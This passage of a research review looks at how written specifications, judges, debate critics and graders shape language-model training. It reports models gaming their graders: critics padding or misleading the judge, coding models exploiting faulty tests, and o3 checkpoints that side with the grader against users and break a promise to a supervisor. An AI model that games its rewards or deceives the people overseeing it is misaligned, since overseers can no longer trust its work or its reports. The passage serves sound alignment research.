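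The objective used to revise written criteria can also go wrong. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) periodically rewrites the guidance that a model follows when it writes rubrics. Each round uses twenty graded cases, half of them the worst available, and responses from an adversary that tries to exploit the rubrics. The adversary's scores were already close to the maximum, so if the guidance were judged only by the adversary's lead over honest responses, the easiest way to shrink that lead would be to write easier rubrics that raise the honest scores. The researchers therefore added a term to the objective that applies when honest scores rise more than a set amount above their starting level. They had to choose numbers for both that amount and the strength of the term.

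### Giving the judge a critic

Developers can give the judge more help in applying the written criteria instead of changing them. In debate, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides after reading both. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

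A single policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as both generator and critic. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. A weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, so one's reward rises only when the other's falls.

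When the judge saw only the solution, the usual pattern appeared. The generator's reward kept rising, the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to the truth, and accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

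Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and a coded check. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. With an even weaker judge, hacking began sooner, but letting the generator reply to the critique made up for this.

The critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a hand-coded penalty for exceeding a word limit, set between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think debate training without such a restriction probably ends in judge hacking by default. Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead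 the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team thinks the results differed because Wells's team started with a model that could already solve most of the problems they used.

In mathematics, the judge answers one question, and a critic can point to the step that fails. None of these experiments tested debate with a rubric. A critic of the medical answer could point out that the advice to call 911 comes after two thousand characters of other material. But that objection can't affect the reward if the judge may score only the listed criteria and none of them mentions where the advice should appear.

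## Giving the specification to the model being trained, 2025 to 2026

A policy trained on a judge's scores usually doesn't see the judge's criteria, but developers can also give it the written specification. OpenAI did this with its safety rules in deliberative alignment, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published new versions of long documents written largely for their models to read.

### How text enters training

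One option is to turn the specification into documents and train the model to predict them, as it predicted web pages in pre-training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a way to do this called synthetic document finetuning. They write several paragraphs about a world in which some claim is true. A language model breaks this description into separate facts, then expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totalling about 10 million tokens. The model being trained gets no reward for agreeing with the documents, but they cite earlier work in which models maintained claims taught this way under hostile questioning, and the claims affected their behaviour on indirectly related tasks.

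Context distillation starts from a model that behaves well when the specification is in its prompt, and trains it to behave the same way without the specification. If *C* is the text of the specification and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x, C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the model refuses a certain request 90% of the time with *C* in its prompt and 30% of the time without it. If we count only whether it refuses, the divergence is 0.79. Once training has raised the 30% to 80%, the divergence is 0.04. In practice, developers sample responses with *C* in the prompt, delete *C*, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The supervised stage of deliberative alignment works like this. The stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues used for rubrics also compares answers with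 and without the text, but they only measured the gap, whereas context distillation trains the model to close it. The loss is lowest when behavior without the text exactly matches behavior with it, so the model also learns any misreading of the text.

Developers can also leave an instruction in the policy's prompt during reinforcement learning, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with their constraints. The instruction affects which responses the policy samples, and the update then changes the probability of those responses given that instruction.

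| Route | What the model reads in training | What drives the update | What it reads in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Articles and memos based on the specification | Predicting the next token | Request only |
| Context distillation | Request only | Matching responses written with the specification in view | Request only |
| Training prompts | Request and instruction | Reward | Request, with or without the instruction |

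### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Bai and colleagues used in 2022 gave a judge 16 short principles. Anthropic published its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in January. It has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude and favoured precision over ease of reading. It treats the document as the final authority on Claude's intended character and intends all other guidance and training to be consistent with it.

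Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to produce training data: material that helps it learn and understand the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might apply, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution can therefore supply a future model with both examples to imitate and rewards. As in deliberative alignment, a mistake in the document, or in how Claude interprets it, could affect several kinds of training data at once.

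In late 2025, Richard Weiss, who was outside Anthropic, found some evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 had learned the wording of its specification. He got the model to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A model trained only on a judge's scores could not have learned the text.

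Anthropic changed the form of the constitution as well as its length. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the 2023 version to new situations, since an instruction that doesn't cover a case gives the model little guidance. The new text explains what Anthropic wants and why. This could help with, for example, the hotline numbers that Mu and colleagues' raters liked to see in replies about self-harm. A rule to include a particular US number fails when the user is in Turkey, but a model that knows the purpose is to connect the person with someone who can help now can look for a number that works there.

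Giving the model reasons also leaves more decisions to it, which is what Kundu and colleagues disliked about their one-line principle. Anthropic has kept some fixed rules to limit this discretion or for a similar purpose. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) lists a ban on helping with bioweapons among the hard constraints.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* opened with an overview mainly for human readers. The rest gave the model direct instructions, including a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the chain of command and dropped most of the detailed style guidance.

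OpenAI gives a similar reason to Anthropic's in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. As models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations that their instructions don't address, and they need to understand people's intentions and values to judge those situations well. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The new Spec says the model can raise this and help the user think it over, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. A rule to send whatever the user asks for, or to block angry emails, would be easier to check but would get many cases wrong.

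In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the change smaller than it looks, because the five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution stresses character and virtue. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two has, if anything, widened, and also objects that OpenAI treated "love humanity" and "be curious" as style guidance when it cut them back.

OpenAI trains its models to respect the Spec but admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is testing new training methods to teach the values. In OpenAI's own compliance tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The company attributes part of the improvement over earlier models to changes in the Spec after it trained those earlier models.

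Neither document sets out a full training procedure. Anthropic names the kinds of data it makes from the constitution but not the amounts. Readers of either text can't tell whether a judge is given all of it or only a few relevant lines, how much the resulting scores count against other rewards, or what happens when those scores conflict with a coded check. Such details can matter a great deal even when the wording stays the same, as with the weights on Mu and colleagues' rules. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of a model's behaviour comes from the document.

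### Looking for conflicts in a specification

Outsiders can, however, test whether a published specification gives clear answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by generating a large number of hard cases. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three reasoning models write a user request for each pair that puts the two values in conflict. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. For each neutral request, they also generated versions in which the user clearly favors one of the values. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

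Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed each model's answer on the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, six models at 5 and six at 2 would just reach that level. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

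Models from different companies may disagree simply because their makers want different things, so the more telling test used five OpenAI models and the 2025 Model Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) assessed each response against the whole Spec. A response failed if the majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models comply | All five models fail |
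|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column shows that total failure became more common as disagreement grew. A clear specification ought to produce the opposite trend, because when five models try very different approaches, it should accept at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many of these cases expose faults in the Spec, and their examples support this. In one, the Spec required the model to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request has both research uses and risks, complying breaks the second principle and refusing breaks the first. But the statistic alone doesn't prove that the Spec is at fault, because a difficult request can make models both disagree and fail even under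 a consistent specification.

The judges often disagreed with each other as well. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on between 67.5% and 76.8% of responses, or 72.3% on average. Some of that is luck. The judges flagged about 40% of responses overall, so if they had flagged that share at random, they would still have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

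$$\kappa = \frac{0.723 - 0.520}{1 - 0.520} \approx 0.42$$

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and found that most came from different readings of the Spec and few from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided a sound list of other topics. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement for factual accuracy. The Spec left unclear whether an omission can be inaccurate. If a developer used either judge to assign rewards, the policy would learn that judge's interpretation, although nobody had written it down.

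In other cases the Spec permitted too much. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence, and the judges passed all five refusals. Some of the models also suggested legal ways to stay safe, but the Spec gave the judges no grounds for preferring these more useful replies.

These rates apply to requests designed to cause trouble and to a version of the Spec that OpenAI has since replaced. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Scenarios on which the judges disagreed would be a good source of better examples.

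### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Trial and error can also improve a specification in the policy's prompt, without changing the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) automates this. It runs the model on sample tasks, then has a language model read the full record, including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The language model describes in words what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the system tests. If one prompt does best on algebra and another on geometry, the system keeps both, rather than only the one with the best average, and tries to combine the useful instructions from each.

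Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which they gave 24,000 attempts. GEPA learned much faster and finished with a substantially higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on AIME 2025. GEPA probably learned faster than GRPO because it can use error messages, while GRPO reduces each attempt to its reward. GEPA can identify a fix from a message such as "the search tool returned nothing because the date was in the wrong format", whereas GRPO would need many attempts to find it.

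This comparison is good evidence for rewriting the prompt when attempts are scarce, but it provides little evidence about runs as large as R1-Zero's. Based on DeepSeek's reported figures, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses in training, more than 200 times as many as GRPO was allowed here. A prompt can only draw on what the model can already do, and the model has to read it again at every use. Updating the weights avoids both limitations. GEPA replaces weight updates with changes to a natural-language prompt, but it still needs a score to decide whether a new prompt is better. For a competition with known answers, a few lines of code can compute that score.

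### Changing the prompt during training

Wording in the prompt can also change how reinforcement learning updates the weights. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that the policy can pass without solving the problem. If the policy exploits the test, it is rewarded, and training makes cheating more likely. Developers who can't find every faulty test can add a sentence to the training prompt saying that exploiting the test is acceptable in this exercise, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The reward stays the same, and the response may too. But the update changes the probability of the response given that prompt, so training reinforces exploiting the test when the prompt permits it, rather than when a user wants working code.

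*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, found that models that learned to exploit their graders on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in this and similar results, the models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Giving the model permission in the training prompt to exploit the grader narrows the difference between what the developer asked for and what the grader rewards, and it partly prevented the wider misbehaviour.

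The word "partly" matters because a model that learns to cheat when a prompt allows it may cheat again whenever a prompt looks similar enough. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context. A developer who tests the model only on ordinary prompts could then miss the misalignment.

### Policies that side with the grader

Inoculation prompting works, as far as it does, because a model can learn different things from the same rewards. The training objective averages the reward over the training prompts, so two policies that respond identically to all of those prompts get the same score, whatever they would do elsewhere. One may be trying to do what its developers want, and the other what its grader will reward. They behave differently only when what the developers want conflicts with what the grader rewards, and a careful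 developer tries to remove such conflicts from training.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind of policy a reward-seeker. In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 gave an even number. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is a poor test, however, because a capable model may recognise it as one and choose the answer it thinks an evaluator wants.

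So they used synthetic documents to change what the model believed. One copy of a model learned from documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a model uses style *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because a model told only about the grader might assume users want the same thing. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The team also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please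 users sometimes appeared to favour the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly favored the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

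The most striking results concern honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded. That is better than lying regardless, but the honesty depended on what the model believed about the grader. Training on exploitable tasks had a similar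 effect. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. One replication, done during a course, can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that something about the o3 run, perhaps its scale or tasks, contributed to the change.

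These findings complicate the case for giving a specification to the model being trained. From a document that explains what a developer wants, the model can also learn what a grader will probably check. A model trying to carry out the developer's intentions and one trying to maximize its score could both study the Model Spec closely and follow it when observed. The new Spec instructs the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task appears to be a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. This guidance is sensible, but a reward-seeking model has a reason to follow it only where it expects to be graded.

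### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

The standard remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks, so that acting on that lesson stops earning reward. This works for a habit such as always moving right in a video game. It may backfire with reward-seeking, which earns reward in every environment that has a grader.

A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that in each environment the policy chooses among several strategies. Strategy *k* has probability *p_k* and reward *r_k*, and the average reward is *r̄*. If a softmax turns adjustable scores into these probabilities, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of strategy *k* is

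$$p_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

At first, the policy uses a trick specific to the environment 60% of the time and works out what the grader rewards 5% of the time. Both strategies earn a reward of 1. Otherwise the policy fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.65, so each successful strategy earns 0.35 more than average. Multiplying this by how often each strategy is used gives a push of 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 toward the trick and 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 toward reasoning about the grader. Equal rewards therefore don't produce equal learning, because the policy uses the trick more often.

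If the same amount of training is divided among many environments, each with its own trick, the model practices each trick in only one environment but practices reasoning about the grader in all of them.

| Environments | Push on each trick | Push on reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.0175 |
| 12 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0175 |

With 12 environments the pushes are equal, and with more the general strategy gains faster. If the general strategy had started at 0.5% instead of 5%, it would have needed 120 environments to draw even. This calculation covers only the first update, but *Physics of RL* follows a toy model through training and finds a similar pattern. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

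Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments, which so far have been mostly qualitative, more formal. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Researchers can use these measurements to compare and test arguments about why traits spread.

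Doing what the user wants also works in almost every environment, so variety alone doesn't favor either that strategy or reward-seeking. Reward-seeking scores higher wherever a grader favors something the user didn't want, such as a medical answer padded with disclaimers. Where the grader is accurate, both strategies score the same, and by the formula above, the one that is more common at the start is reinforced more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as the rich getting richer, and emphasizes what a model has learned before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Documents about a constitution might help most at that stage, by making the policy more likely to start out acting on its developers' reasons.
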